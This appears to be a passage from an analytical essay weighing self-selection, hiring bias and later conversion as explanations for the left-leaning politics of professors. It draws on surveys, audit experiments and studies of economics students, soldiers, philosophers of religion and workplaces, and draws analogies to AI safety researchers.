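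Gross and his colleagues noted in a footnote to their 2011 field experiment that scholars who reject a field's main theories get poor reviews. They said it was unclear whether this reflects political bias or the scepticism that supporters of any theory feel toward its rivals. Wood, who quotes the footnote in a commentary for the National Association of Scholars, replies that anyone can describe discrimination against conservatives as scholarly judgement.

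The defence has some force for papers and grant applications, since reviewers are there to assess arguments. It is weaker for hiring, because Inbar and Lammers, like Peters and colleagues, specified that the two candidates were equally qualified. Inbar and Lammers also point out that many political beliefs can't be shown to be false, unlike the belief that the earth is flat. A person who thinks abortion is murder can still do excellent research on memory or prejudice.

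### Keeping quiet

Conservative academics report a more hostile climate than liberals do. Inbar and Lammers asked whether respondents felt hostility toward their beliefs, feared expressing them and expected discrimination. On a seven-point scale, conservatives averaged 4.7, moderates 3.7 and liberals 1.9. Only about 18 of the respondents were conservative, but larger surveys found similar differences. In FIRE's *Silence in the Classroom* (2024), which covered 6,269 faculty at 55 institutions, 55 percent of conservatives said they at least occasionally hid their views to keep their jobs. The figure for liberals was 17 percent, according to the Washington Examiner's *College faculty survey reveals conservatives not seen as ‘positive fit’*. The Thompson Center reported that, among Madison faculty who voiced controversial opinions, conservatives were also more likely than liberals to report consequences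 such as warnings from administrators.

These are reports of fear and experience, and a person can misjudge why a colleague was cold or an administrator stepped in. But conservatives' silence has effects whether or not their fear is justified. In Inbar and Lammers's first survey, 18 percent of respondents called themselves conservative on economic issues and 10 percent on foreign policy. Respondents overestimated how far left their average colleague was on both. If psychologists make this mistake about their own field, students probably do too. By hiding their views, conservatives therefore strengthen the liberal reputation that, on Gross and Fosse's theory, deters the next generation of conservatives.

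Keeping quiet about politics also protects people, because a committee can't easily penalise views it doesn't know about. A spokesman for the University of Wisconsin–Madison told Wisconsin Public Radio that asking about political affiliation during hiring is illegal. AI safety employers, by contrast, can openly ask applicants how dangerous they think AI is. A political theorist's publications are more likely to reveal their politics than a chemist's are. So exclusion should be strongest where research touches on politics, and Kaufmann did find more support for discrimination in the social sciences and humanities than in science and engineering. That fits the steeper tilt in the humanities, but it makes exclusion in hiring an unlikely explanation for why most scientists and engineers at research universities also lean left.

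### Testing conduct with fictitious students

People answering survey questions like these have to imagine a decision. A correspondence audit is a field experiment that sends matched messages from fictitious people who differ in one trait, then compares the replies. In one released in 2011, Fosse, Gross and Joseph Ma posed as undergraduates preparing to apply for doctoral programmes and emailed the directors of graduate study in leading departments of sociology, political science, economics, history and English. The emails described similar academic backgrounds and asked whether the student would be a good fit.

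Some of the emails didn't mention politics. In others, the sender mentioned spending "a few intense months" working for either Barack Obama's or John McCain's presidential campaign. The researchers compared how often and how quickly directors replied, and independent raters of mixed politics scored the replies for information, warmth and enthusiasm. Directors answered the Obama emails slightly more often and slightly faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers found no significant evidence of bias on the other measures either.

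Wood accepts the result as valid for the experiment Fosse, Gross and Ma ran, but calls the experiment "essentially worthless". He objects first that few American conservatives regard McCain as one of their own, though the experiment depended on how professors saw him. The researchers expected most professors to place McCain on the right, especially after he chose Sarah Palin as his running mate, and they feared that an email from a George W. Bush supporter would look fake. Wood finds it telling that they expected so much hostility to Bush supporters in an experiment meant to find out whether such hostility existed. The researchers conceded that a Bush supporter, or a student who planned research on conservative themes, might have met more bias.

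Wood's objection to the choice of test is stronger. Graduate directors want applicants and have little reason to discourage a qualified student who writes to them. He expects bias to appear later, when an admissions committee chooses among candidates. Fosse, Gross and Ma acknowledged that they had tested only an early stage. They argued that prejudice works mainly through quick, automatic reactions, so a strong bias should have affected even a hurried reply. That may be true of warmth and enthusiasm, but a director can send a student a friendly email and later rank their application below another.

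Other researchers have run much larger experiments on college administrators. In *The Intersection of Racial and Partisan Discrimination*, Druckman and Shafranek (2018) emailed undergraduate admissions offices at 1,521 four-year colleges to ask for information. The sender had a typically white or typically Black male name and had belonged to the Young Democrats, the Young Republicans, a political discussion club or a non-political civics club. Seventy-one percent of the colleges replied. Druckman and Shafranek mention some evidence of partisan discrimination in their abstract, but in their main test neither party label significantly changed the chance of a reply.

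The researchers did find a gap for Black students who mentioned politics of any kind. Colleges answered 66 percent of their emails and 75 percent of the others. This suggests that reply rates can reveal discrimination, which makes the absence of a clear party effect more informative. But the researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing preliminary results, so it needs to be repeated.

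Jessica Khan began two experiments after hearing a speaker from Turning Point USA, a conservative student organisation, claim that conservatives have a harder time starting clubs and inviting speakers. *Conservative college students don't face greater barriers to campus resources* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, a fictitious student emailed administrators at 1,470 colleges about starting a club. They answered the conservative version 66 percent of the time and the liberal version 65 percent. In the second, a student asked administrators at 1,439 institutions to reserve a room for a guest speaker on political issues. About 54 percent replied to each version. The replies were equally helpful, and the surrounding county's 2016 vote made no difference.

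Khan also sent a politically neutral version, so each version went to roughly 480 or 490 administrators. With groups that size, chance alone could shift the difference between two reply rates by about six percentage points either way. Her results therefore rule out that conservatives were much less likely to get a reply, but not that they were at a disadvantage of three or four points.

### Whether the surveys and the audits conflict

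Professors vote on academic jobs, but Khan and, for the most part, Druckman and Shafranek tested administrators. Only Fosse, Gross and Ma wrote to professors, and answering an email takes little effort. As Druckman and Shafranek note, an office can send information to every student who asks, but giving one person a job means refusing others. A professor might help every student who writes and still favour the liberal when two good candidates compete for one post. So all the audits could find equal treatment even if the survey answers were honest.

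Majority voting can magnify a bias that only a minority of voters hold. Suppose a liberal and a conservative of equal merit compete for a post. In Inbar and Lammers's survey, 37.5 percent of respondents admitted at least some inclination to favor the liberal. If that share of voters always backs the liberal and the rest choose at random, each vote goes to the liberal with probability 0.375 + (0.625 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69. With five people voting independently, the liberal wins 82 percent of the time.

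But most contests are not that close. If one in five is a tie on merit, and each side wins half of the rest, the liberal's overall chance is (0.2 × 0.82) + (0.8 × 0.5), or 56 percent, which gives an acceptance ratio of about 1.3. Even that is probably too high for a single hiring decision, since people who are "somewhat" inclined to favour a liberal won't always do so, and committees often don't know a candidate's politics. A ratio of 1.3 could not by itself produce four or five liberals for each conservative. Repeated at admission to graduate school, hiring and tenure, it would multiply the ratio of liberals to conservatives by 2.2.

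Comparing professors with other people who hold doctorates would help show how much sorting happens after graduate school. The Madison report makes this comparison, but news accounts disagree about its figures. Nine percent of the university's faculty called themselves conservative. The College Fix gives the share among Americans with doctorates as 12 percent, while The Badger Herald, a student newspaper at the university, gives 21 percent. If 12 percent is correct, hiring bias can explain little of the shortage of conservatives on Madison's faculty. If 21 percent is correct, conservatives are less than half as common on the faculty as among doctorate holders, though many of those outside academia may have preferred other work.

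### When fear of rejection keeps people away

Wood thinks the exclusion that matters most happens before anyone applies. He told Inside Higher Ed that a student would have to be "pretty obtuse" not to see that an academic career means a lifetime among liberals, and he accused Gross and his colleagues of setting up "a false opposition" between bias and self-selection. Gross replied that this "is still a self-selection story", but that doesn't settle whether the student would have decided differently if committees were fair.

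American courts have faced a similar question about race. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a case about a trucking company, the Supreme Court held that people who had never applied for a job could still be victims of discrimination if they could prove they would have applied had the employer not discriminated. The same test can distinguish self-selection from exclusion here. Conservatives who expect fair treatment but don't want to spend a career among liberals are self-selecting, because they would stay away in any case. Those who want the job but don't apply because they correctly expect to lose close votes over their politics are excluded, even though no committee rejects them, because they would apply if the profession were fair.

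Some conservatives may also stay away because they expect bias that isn't there. Khan's results suggest that the Turning Point speaker was wrong about barriers to clubs and speakers, at least at the first inquiry. A student who gave up on academia after hearing that claim would be acting on bad information, without any hiring committee having turned them away. But the fear of losing a close vote has some support, because a sizeable minority of academics say they would vote against a conservative.

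Gross suggested telling talented right-leaning students that they would be welcome in academia. That would help students who overestimate the bias but mislead any who have judged it correctly. Tahk told The College Fix that hiring bias and self-selection can both operate, and that some conservatives may opt out because of the academic climate. He would not estimate how much each contributes from his survey alone. The Add Health figures can't show this either, because they count both conservatives who disliked the idea of academia and those who feared its hiring committees as graduates who did not seek a doctorate.

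## The case that views change after entry

The self-selection and exclusion explanations both assume that people's politics are already settled when they consider an academic career. Universities might also change people's politics. Those who argue this often conflate the claim that professors convert their students with the claim that academic life converts the professors themselves. The first would matter here because every professor was once a student. The evidence on students is much better than the evidence on professors.

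### Whether professors convert students

The claim that professors indoctrinate students has had political consequences. Baum and colleagues report that Florida and Ohio have restricted what public universities may teach, and that employees of Texas public universities have lost their jobs over concerns about liberal bias. Besides counting Democrats at 33 flagships, they tested the claim at one of them, a selective university that usually admits fewer than 20 percent of applicants. They linked the transcripts of 43,321 students who entered between 2010 and 2018 to campus surveys and voter files.

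Students there did move left. Among the 5,646 who answered the survey's political question more than once, the liberal share rose from 61 to 69 percent during college. Only 21 percent changed position, and about three-quarters of those moved left. Ninety-four percent of the students who began as liberals stayed liberal, while 68 percent of those who began as conservatives stayed conservative and 14 percent became liberal.

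Liberal students also took more courses with Democratic instructors, so a simple comparison would mislead. A liberal student may pick sociology, meet mostly Democratic instructors and graduate as a liberal without being influenced by them. In departments where Democrats taught ten percentage points more of the courses, the share of liberal students was 3.6 points higher. This link was more than twice as strong in upper-level courses, where students have more choice. The timing also suggests that views affect course choices. Students who moved left and students who moved right both took about 50 percent of their courses with Democrats while their views were shifting. The students who moved left took more, by about two points, only after that.

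To separate influence from choice, Baum and colleagues compared students who took the same course when different people taught it. In 78 percent of courses the university offered only one section per semester, so a student who wanted a different instructor would usually have had to wait. The main analysis covers introductory and intermediate courses, which students often have to take in a set order. Students who got a Democrat had the same mix of political views at entry as students who got someone else. In simplified form, the model is:

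**party after college = β × Democratic instructor + course effect + ψ × politics at entry + other controls + error**

The course effect controls for whatever a course's students have in common, including the subject and the kind of student the course attracts. The coefficient β is then the change in a student's chance of being a Democrat after college associated with having a Democrat teach the course.

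Without adjusting for course choice, each course a student takes with a Democratic instructor is associated with a 0.6-percentage-point higher chance that the student is a Democrat. The difference disappears among students in the same field. In the full model, the estimated effect is −0.12 points per course and not statistically significant. With 95 percent confidence, taking 3.2 more lower-level courses with Democrats (one standard deviation) raises a student's chance of being a Democrat by no more than 0.46 percentage points, or about 22 students in an entering class of about 4,800.

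That bound is for the average student, and the evidence is weaker for the students a professor might most plausibly sway. For students who arrived as moderates, the estimated rise of 2.6 points per 3.2 courses was not statistically significant, but an effect of that size remains possible. The instructors also differed less than their party labels suggest. Among Republican professors who donate to campaigns, donations are slightly to the left of the national average, so the study can't show what effect a faculty with many firm conservatives would have.

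In the humanities and social sciences, where critics expect the most indoctrination, Democratic instructors seemed to make students slightly more likely to end up Republican, by 0.6 points for every 1.7 courses. This result mostly disappears when the analysis includes upper-level courses, so it is weak evidence of a backlash.

One reason for the null result may be that people who teach the same course teach much the same material. Baum and colleagues searched 435,000 course descriptions for phrases the Trump administration had flagged, on subjects such as race, feminism and diversity programmes. Democrats used these phrases about as often as other instructors of the same course. Student demand seemed to matter more. When the share of liberal students in a department rose by ten percentage points, the share of its courses with such phrases rose by nearly five, because the department added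 new courses. But course descriptions don't show how an instructor handles a topic in class.

### How fields and classmates can matter when instructors' party does not

The subject a student chooses seems to affect their politics. *Changing Minds* (Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer, 2025) uses HERI surveys in which about 300,000 students at 477 colleges reported their politics on arrival and again at graduation. The share on the left rose by about seven points overall, by more than ten among humanities and social science majors, and by only two or three among business and economics majors.

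Part of that contrast reflects who picks which major, so Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer compared students who had arrived with similar politics, policy opinions, life goals and intended majors. Humanities and social science majors were still about 4 points more likely than natural science majors to graduate on the left, and business and economics majors about 6 points less likely. Students who turn left in their first year and then switch from business to sociology could distort this comparison, because their views changed before they switched. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer tested for this by using students' intended majors to predict their final ones, and report that such switching does not bias their main estimates.

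They also studied colleges that suddenly added places in business and economics, sometimes because of a donation. The share of students in those subjects rose by about 4 percentage points, and the share graduating on the left fell by about 3. If the expansions had affected only the students who changed subject, roughly three in four of them would have had to abandon the left, which is hard to believe. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer acknowledge that the expansions may have changed other things, such as the courses students took outside their major.

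A subject can influence students even if the instructor's party makes no difference. A Democrat and a Republican who teach the same introduction to sociology will probably both assign readings on inequality, and both may leave their students more concerned about it. In Baum and colleagues' equation, that influence is part of the course effect, so β can be zero even if the course changes the views of everyone who takes it.

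The two studies still differ on why students change. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer credit teaching. In humanities departments whose faculty were one standard deviation more liberal, students moved left by a further 0.08 standard deviations. They estimate that fellow students' politics explain at most a tenth of a major's effect. At the flagship, by contrast, Baum and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.07) between how far a major's students moved left and how many of their courses had Democratic instructors. They did find a small effect of classmates, with a ten-point rise in the share of liberals among a student's classmates raising the chance of being a Democrat by 0.5 points.

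Some of the disagreement may come from how views are measured, since people can change their political label more easily than their party registration. The same-course comparison is the stronger evidence on professors' influence, because departments with more liberal faculty may also have different syllabuses and attract students who were about to move left anyway.

Fellow students may matter more outside class. In *Education and Partisanship*, Firoozi (2026) studied a University of California policy that gave an admissions preference to the top 4 percent of each high school class. Applicants just above the cut-off were much like those just below it, but were more likely to attend a selective campus. Each year completed at a selective campus lowered later Republican registration by 2 to 3 points. Among students who already had an offer from a less selective University of California campus,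 the shift was mostly from Republican to no party.

Firoozi thinks peers are the main cause. In his survey of applicants, those who had attended elite colleges named peers as the biggest influence on their politics, ahead of professors and parents. People may misjudge what influenced them, so the survey is weaker evidence than the admissions cut-off comparison. But he also found that an extra year of late high school lowers Republican registration by 2 to 3 points, so schooling can move people away from the Republican Party without professors.

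Students partly choose the peers who will influence them, because they consider other students' politics when choosing a college. *Political Views and College Choices in a Polarized America* (Acton, Cook and Ugalde, 2025) estimates, from students' choices between hypothetical colleges, that liberals would pay $2,617 more for a college where the share of conservatives was ten percentage points lower. Conservatives would pay $2,201 more for the same reduction in the share of liberals.

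College may add a good deal to the leftward tilt of graduates, the group from which professors come. In Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer's sample, 28 percent of students were on the left when they arrived and 28 percent on the right. By graduation the left had gained about 7.5 points and the right had lost about 3.3, leaving 1.4 liberals for every conservative. The politics of young adults who don't attend college stay roughly stable between 18 and 30, so age alone probably doesn't explain the shift. But the shift happens to graduates in general, so it can explain why professors are to the left of other graduates only to the extent that future professors choose the majors that move students furthest left.

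### Whether academic life converts professors

The best-known evidence that professors themselves change comes from *Political Disparities in the Academy* (Wright, Motz and Nixon, 2019), which reanalysed a national survey of faculty that Henry Turner and Charles Spaulding carried out between 1959 and 1964. The survey asked professors which party they belonged to, when they had first joined it, and when, if ever, they had changed. About 40 percent had changed party, and about 60 percent of those had moved to the Democrats. Most of the changes happened after the person became a professor.

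Wright (2019), a criminologist, summarised the study in an article with the same title. About three-quarters of the professors were Democrats, with a ratio of about 15:1 in sociology and parity in the geological sciences. Professors were more likely to become Democrats in fields that Democrats already dominated, and changed party less often in more balanced fields. Wright suggests that professors respond to incentives to fit in, much as new members of criminal gangs adjust their behaviour and values to match the group's.

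The timing of these changes is weak evidence that the job caused them. Someone who could first vote at 21, became a professor at 30 and answered the survey at 50 would have had nine voting years before entering the profession and twenty after. If people changed party at a constant rate and the job had no influence, about 69 percent of the changes would still come after entry. The survey covered only faculty, so it can't show whether lawyers or engineers of the same age changed party less often. Professors also dated these changes from memory, sometimes decades later, so some may have misdated a change or forgotten an earlier allegiance.

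The parties were changing too. Older respondents had lived through the 1930s, when many Americans outside universities also became Democrats. In 1952, 41 percent of Yale's faculty favoured the Republican Dwight Eisenhower for president, but only 11 percent favoured Joseph McCarthy in that year's Wisconsin Senate race, according to *college electors part 3* (2025). At Princeton in 1964, 4 percent supported the conservative Republican Barry Goldwater. Two polls at different universities don't establish a trend, but some Yale professors who favoured Eisenhower did not favour McCarthy. A professor who left the Republicans over McCarthy or Goldwater may have kept the same opinions.

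The 40 percent figure is also not a good guide to the present. Heterodox Academy notes that Republicans became more consistently conservative and Democrats more consistently progressive between the 1970s and the 2000s. Switching parties is therefore a bigger step than it was in 1960.

The pattern across fields is harder to dismiss, though its cause is uncertain. The survey recorded each field's majority after the changes, so a field could have a Democratic majority because many of its members had become Democrats. Sociologists may also have moved left because of what they studied, not because of pressure from colleagues.

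Recent voter records don't depend on memory. Chin and colleagues found that changes in individuals' party registration lowered the Democratic share of one state's public university faculty by 2.6 points between 2014 and 2024, and the Republican share by 1.7. Because there were fewer Republicans to begin with, the number of Democrats per Republican still rose, from about 3.1 to 3.3. At that rate, the ratio would be about 1.2 times as high after thirty years. But registration can lag behind opinion, and some professors may have grown wary of registering with a party as politicians in that state tried to weaken tenure and end diversity programmes.

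Differences in professors' politics by age could reflect differences between generations, so they don't establish that views change after entry. Harvard Magazine reports that in the Gross and Simmons survey, 49.4 percent of professors aged 50 to 64 were liberal, compared with about a third of the youngest group. It also reports that in 1969, younger faculty were more liberal than older faculty. The professors aged 50 to 64 in the later survey had been in their teens and twenties around 1969. A liberal generation growing older could produce both results without anyone changing their mind, and would also explain why the share falls to 36.9 percent among professors aged 65 and over.

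### How much conversion could add

We can use Wright and colleagues' figures to estimate roughly how much party-switching could have added to the tilt. Of every 100 professors, about 24 had moved to the Democrats and 16 had made some other change. If all 16 had left the Democrats, the party's net gain was eight. If we count all non-Democrats as Republicans, that gain would have turned a split of 67 Democrats and 33 Republicans into 75 and 25. The gain was larger if some of the 16 had gone from Republican to independent, but some professors switched before their academic careers began.

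The table sets this estimate beside the others. The last two rows count Democrats per Republican instead of liberals per conservative.

| Change | Odds before | Odds after | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates choosing doctoral study (Add Health) | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Students' views during college (Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Professors' changes of party up to 1959–64 (Wright and colleagues) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
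| The same professors' registrations, 2014–24 (Chin and colleagues) | 3.1 | 3.3 | 1.06 |

Only the first row measures selection, and it covers a single step. If there were no selection, 100 future professors would start with the politics of the American public, with 18 liberals and 33 conservatives among them. About 24 of the 33 conservatives would then have to become liberals to reach the 4.9 liberals per conservative found among professors. No study has found conversion close to that scale.

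Conversion could account for more of the gap between doctoral students and professors. Of every 100 Add Health doctoral students, 18 were conservative, and about seven of them would have to become liberals to match the professors' ratio of 4.9 liberals per conservative. If professors who call themselves "slightly" liberal or conservative count as left or right, the ratio to match is 3.1, and two converts would be enough. At the flagship university that Baum and colleagues studied, 14 percent of conservative students became liberal during college. The same rate among the 18 conservatives would produce two or three converts, enough to reach the lower ratio but fewer than half the seven needed for the higher one.

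## Other occupations that attract people with prior commitments

Few studies of professors measure the same people before and after they enter the profession. Researchers have done this for economics students, soldiers and American workers who change jobs. In these studies, people usually differed from others before they started, and the evidence that the work then changed them is weaker.

### Economics students and their donations

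Economic theory often assumes that people pursue their own interests, and critics suspect that students who learn the theory start to act that way. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan made the best-known case for this in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993). By 1996 they thought that anyone who denied the effect faced "a heavy burden of proof".

Most of the evidence came from laboratory games in which players choose between keeping money and benefiting the group. Economics courses teach which move earns a player the most, so a student may treat the game as an exam question and behave differently outside the laboratory. The results also conflicted. Carter and Irons concluded from a bargaining experiment in 1991 that economists are "born, not made". Yezer and colleagues left envelopes of money in classrooms in 1996, and economics students returned more of them than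 other students did.

*Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) studied real donations instead. Each semester, students at the University of Zurich chose whether to give 7 Swiss francs (about $4.20) to a loan fund for needy students and 5 francs (about $3) to a fund for foreign students. They gave nothing unless they ticked a box. Over five semesters from 1998 to 2001, 28,586 students made 96,783 of these decisions. New students made their first decision before attending any lectures, so economics teaching at the university could not have influenced it.

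The table shows how often students gave to at least one fund.

| Stage of study | Economics students (%) | Other students (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision, before any lecture | 68.0 | 72.8 | 5 |
| First two years, including that decision | 67.2 | 71.1 | 4 |
| After the intermediate exams | 56.1 | 69.9 | 14 |
| Doctoral study | 61.3 | 60.6 | −1 |

Economics students were less generous from the start, which suggests self-selection. After the exams, students specialise in either business or political economy, the Zurich name for what most universities call economics, so the wider gap at that point may reflect this division rather than teaching. Business students gave 54 percent of the time and political economists 66 percent. Frey and Meier had earlier records for some of these students. Before specialising, 61 percent of the future business students had given, compared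 with 73 percent of the future political economists. The students who went on to study the most economic theory had started out slightly more generous than the average student.

In both groups, the share who gave fell by about seven percentage points after they specialised. But these percentages don't follow a fixed set of people, and many students fail the exams and leave. So Frey and Meier also compared each student's decisions over time, using the 7,129 students who had changed their decision at least once. They found no significant effect of studying economics, but their margins of error, converted into percentages, are consistent with a fall of about three points among political economists and about six among business students, relative to students of other subjects.

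A fall in giving also doesn't have to come from what a course teaches. Veterinary courses aren't known for teaching selfishness, but when veterinary students moved to the main stage of their degree, their donations dropped by 8 points relative to those of arts students, slightly more than the drop among business students.

The difference at entry is hard to interpret. Students from high schools with an economics focus were 3.9 points less likely to give, and Frey and Meier could not tell whether those schools had changed their pupils or attracted less generous ones. Economics students still gave less after allowing for this. In a separate survey with 2,321 usable replies, economics students were on average further to the right and more critical of the funds. Among students with similar politics, incomes and opinions of the funds, those in economics were more likely to give than others. Political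 views that economics students held before they enrolled may partly explain behavior that seemed selfish.

### Soldiers before and after training

In the United States, much of the sorting into military service happens before anyone enlists, although armies try to change their recruits and should be a good place to find change after entry. Bachman and colleagues used national surveys of more than 100,000 high school seniors from the classes of 1984 to 1991, and contacted over 15,000 of them again a year or two after graduation. Plans to serve accounted for about a third of the variation in who enlisted among men and about a seventh among women. Students with high grades or college-educated parents enlisted less often, and those who found military work attractive enlisted more often. Bachman and colleagues think these traits matter mainly because they influence what young people plan to do.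 Gross and Fosse's typecasting theory also holds that the main sorting happens when people form their career aspirations.

According to *Distinctive Military Attitudes among U.S. Enlistees, 1976-1997* (2000), young men entering the forces were only slightly more hawkish than those entering civilian work. Senior officers held more conservative and militant views than civilians on many issues. This doesn't show that service changed their views, because officers enter by a different route from enlisted men, and senior officers are the ones who stayed and were promoted.

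Differences between people entering an occupation and their peers may already be an early effect of the occupation. *Attitudes and opportunities* (2008) compared American high school seniors with students entering the US Naval Academy to study both self-selection and "anticipatory socialization", in which people adopt the outlook of a group they expect to join. Someone who decides at 15 to become an officer may have adopted military opinions by 18. In a survey on the first day of training, those opinions would look like a reason for joining, even though they were partly a result of the decision to join.

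German conscription allowed a closer comparison because young men had to serve but could choose military or civilian service. *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues, 2012) followed about 1,300 of them for six years from high school, about 250 of whom went into the military. Those who chose the military were already less agreeable (less warm and cooperative), less anxious and less open to new experiences. After training, they were also less agreeable than a comparison group of men who had chosen civilian service, and they still were five years later. In WashU's *Military service changes personality, makes vets less agreeable*, Jackson described the changes as small. Other traits changed in much the same way in both groups, so the researchers thought young adulthood explained most of the maturing that people credit to the army.

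*Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development* (Schult and Sparfeldt, 2015) repeated the comparison with data from a representative German household survey. Again, the men who chose military service scored lower on agreeableness, by a third of a standard deviation. But agreeableness stayed stable in both groups, and conscientiousness rose in both. Both studies therefore found a difference at entry, but only the first found an effect of training. Both measured personality, which may be harder to change than an opinion about defence policy or the risks of AI.

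Choosing an occupation and changing while in it can also be parts of one process. *The Gender Gap on the Socio-cultural Cleavage* (Kamphorst, Hooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes "selection into socialization", in which people choose a path because they expect it to shape them. In surveys that followed the same German and Dutch people over time, support for green and socially liberal parties rose after people entered higher education, most clearly in fields with a lot of cultural and communicative work, such as the arts, humanities and social sciences. Kamphorst and colleagues note that van Ditmars and Shorrocks, who also followed individuals, found no matching political shift after changes in education or employment. If selection into socialization is common, a recruit's views at entry and later changes in them may both result from the same wish to become a certain kind of person.

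### Philosophers of religion

Philosophers of religion study whether God exists, among other questions, and many of them had an answer before they began. In their 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers at leading departments, David Bourget and David Chalmers found that about 15 percent of all respondents accepted or leaned toward theism, compared with about 72 percent of those who specialised in philosophy of religion. The survey included only a few dozen of these specialists, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

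One explanation is that specialists know the arguments for God's existence best and find them convincing. Another is that believers are more likely to take up the subject. Helen De Cruz asked philosophers of religion why they had entered the field and whether their work had changed their minds. She reports in *Religious Beliefs and Philosophical Views* (2018) that faith had drawn many of them in. Some had since changed their beliefs, though not all in the same direction, and some theists had become atheists or agnostics.

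De Cruz's evidence supports self-selection, but it can't show how much of the gap self-selection explains. Like Wright and colleagues' survey of professors, hers relied on memory. It also covered only people still working in the field, so it would have missed a believer who lost their faith and moved to the philosophy of science, or an atheist who disliked the subject and left. It would be much more informative to record students' beliefs before their first course in philosophy of religion, then follow both those who specialised in it and those who didn't.

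Of the occupations considered here, philosophy of religion is the closest to AI safety, because the belief that draws people in is also what they study. A chemist's opinion of the Republican Party has no bearing on chemistry, and a Zurich student's donation doesn't test an economic theory. But a philosopher who enters the field because they believe in God will spend a career examining arguments for and against that belief. Similarly, someone who takes up AI safety because they think advanced AI could cause a disaster may spend years studying how likely that is. In both fields, an outsider can't easily tell whether someone's current views come from their expertise or from the belief that led them to join.

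The belief also affects who stays. A philosopher who stops believing in God, or an AI safety researcher who decides that the danger is small, may lose the main reason for doing the work, whereas an economist who becomes more generous can remain an economist. How strongly agreement in such a field counts as evidence therefore depends on who leaves, as well as on how many believed before they joined.

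### Party and workplace across the labour market

Occupations throughout the American economy differ in their politics, and professors are an extreme case. *Political Sorting in the U.S. Labor Market* (Chinoy and Koenen, 2024) matched LinkedIn profiles with voter records for 34.5 million people in 30 states and the District of Columbia. Among the largest occupations, real estate brokers, chief executives and financial managers leaned most Republican, while writers, social workers, professors and counsellors leaned most Democratic. Subtracting the Democratic share from the Republican share puts the two ends of this range more than 40 points apart.

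Most workplaces are much more politically mixed than that suggests. Chinoy and Koenen found that a Democrat's or Republican's colleague was 10 percent more likely to share their party than a random person from the same local labour market. The figure fell to 3.7 percent after they adjusted for people's age, sex, race, education, occupation, industry and neighbourhood. Without those adjustments, workplaces were more divided by party than by race, but less divided by party than by sex.

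Justin Frake, Reuben Hurst and Max Kagan found similar sorting in a 2026 study that linked voter records to employment profiles. The average Democrat's co-workers were 11.7 percentage points more Democratic than the average Republican's, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Democrats are more politically segregated than are Republicans* (2026). Among people in the same place, industry and occupation, the difference was 2.9 points. Sorting had barely changed since 2012, although American politics had become more polarised.

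Frake and colleagues found more sorting among political donors and senior executives. The Ross School of Business's *Check politics at the door?* takes this as a sign that workers are partly choosing like-minded colleagues, since these people have the most freedom to decide where they work. That is plausible for donors, but boards and owners also choose executives more carefully, so the stronger sorting among executives could come from the executives' choices or from those of the boards and owners.

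To find out whether jobs change people's politics, Chinoy and Koenen studied about 1.1 million people who changed employer once between 2013 and 2021. Suppose two people make similar moves from company A to company B, one in 2015 and the other in 2017, and a researcher compares their 2016 party registration with that of B's staff. The later mover has not yet worked at B, so any resemblance must come from selection. If the earlier mover resembles B's staff more closely, the extra resemblance measures B's influence. This works only if early and late movers were equally inclined to choose politically compatible employers. The data fit that assumption reasonably well, because people who moved after 2017 showed about the same resemblance whichever year they moved.

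Half of these people had not registered with either main party in 2012. For them, moving from a workplace with no Republicans to one with only Republicans raised the chance of registering as a Republican by about 5 percentage points, and the effect for Democrats was similar. Few people make such an extreme move. If the effect is proportional, moving from a workplace that is 40 percent Democratic to one that is 60 percent Democratic would raise the chance of registering as a Democrat by about one point. Among people already registered with a main party, Chinoy and Koenen found no effect and could rule out one larger than about 0.9 points, even for the extreme move.

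Overall, they attribute about 80 percent of the link between workers' and workplaces' politics to selection and 20 percent to the workplace's influence. However, the earlier movers had spent only one to three years in their new jobs, while a professor may spend thirty years among the same colleagues. Here too, registration can lag behind opinion. "Selection" covers employers' choices as well as workers', so the 80 percent includes any exclusion by employers.

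### What workers would give up

Chinoy and Koenen measured workers' preferences with two survey experiments. In the first, they showed people pairs of job advertisements for work that interested them and varied the salaries at random. Some advertisements used words that don't refer to a party but are more common at companies with many Democrats, such as "community", "empower" and "impact". The median Democrat would have given up 2.9 percent of their salary, or about $1,700 a year, for a job described this way. The median Republican would have given up 2.4 percent to avoid it. A quarter of Democrats would have given up more than 6 percent, and a quarter of Republicans more than 6.9 percent.

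In the second experiment, the researchers described the co-workers and the company directly. Democrats would have given up 3.3 percent of their salary, and Republicans 4 percent, for a workplace where the share of Democrats was about 24 percentage points closer to what they preferred. Both groups would have given up 8 to 10 percent to avoid a company that donated to the other party. These choices were hypothetical, and turning down real money is harder.

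A field experiment with a US software company avoids that problem. *Do Diversity Claims Cause Labor Market Sorting by Political Partisanship?* reports that an employer's claims about diversity put off Republican job seekers more than others. A follow-up survey suggested that this was because Republicans disagreed with the message and also inferred other things about the employer from it. The disagreement is a matter of taste, but the inferences could include an expectation of unfair treatment, as they may for conservatives who avoid academia.

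In these experiments, researchers changed a job's political signals while keeping the work the same, which the research on professors hasn't done. The results show that such signals can affect who wants a job, as typecasting predicts, but not that the effect is large enough to explain academia. In Chinoy and Koenen's model, workers' preferences produce about as much political segregation as the pair found in the labour market. But that is the 10 percent figure, far short of the four or five liberals for each conservative in academia.

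The table compares the evidence for each group.

| Group | Difference at entry | Change afterwards | Strength of design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich economics students (Frey and Meier) | 5 points less likely to donate before their first lecture | No significant change within individuals, but small falls remain possible | Strong: real choices, with repeated decisions by the same students |
| American enlistees (Bachman and colleagues; *Distinctive Military Attitudes among U.S. Enlistees, 1976-1997*) | Slightly more hawkish; many had planned to serve | Unclear, since officers and recruits are different groups | Good on who enlists, weak on change |
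| German conscripts (Jackson and colleagues; Schult and Sparfeldt) | Less agreeable in both studies | Slightly less agreeable in one study, no change in the other | Moderate: repeated measurements, but the men chose their type of service |
| Philosophers of religion (De Cruz) | Many say faith drew them in; nobody measured their beliefs beforehand | Some changed their minds, in different directions | Weak: relies on memory and omits people who left |
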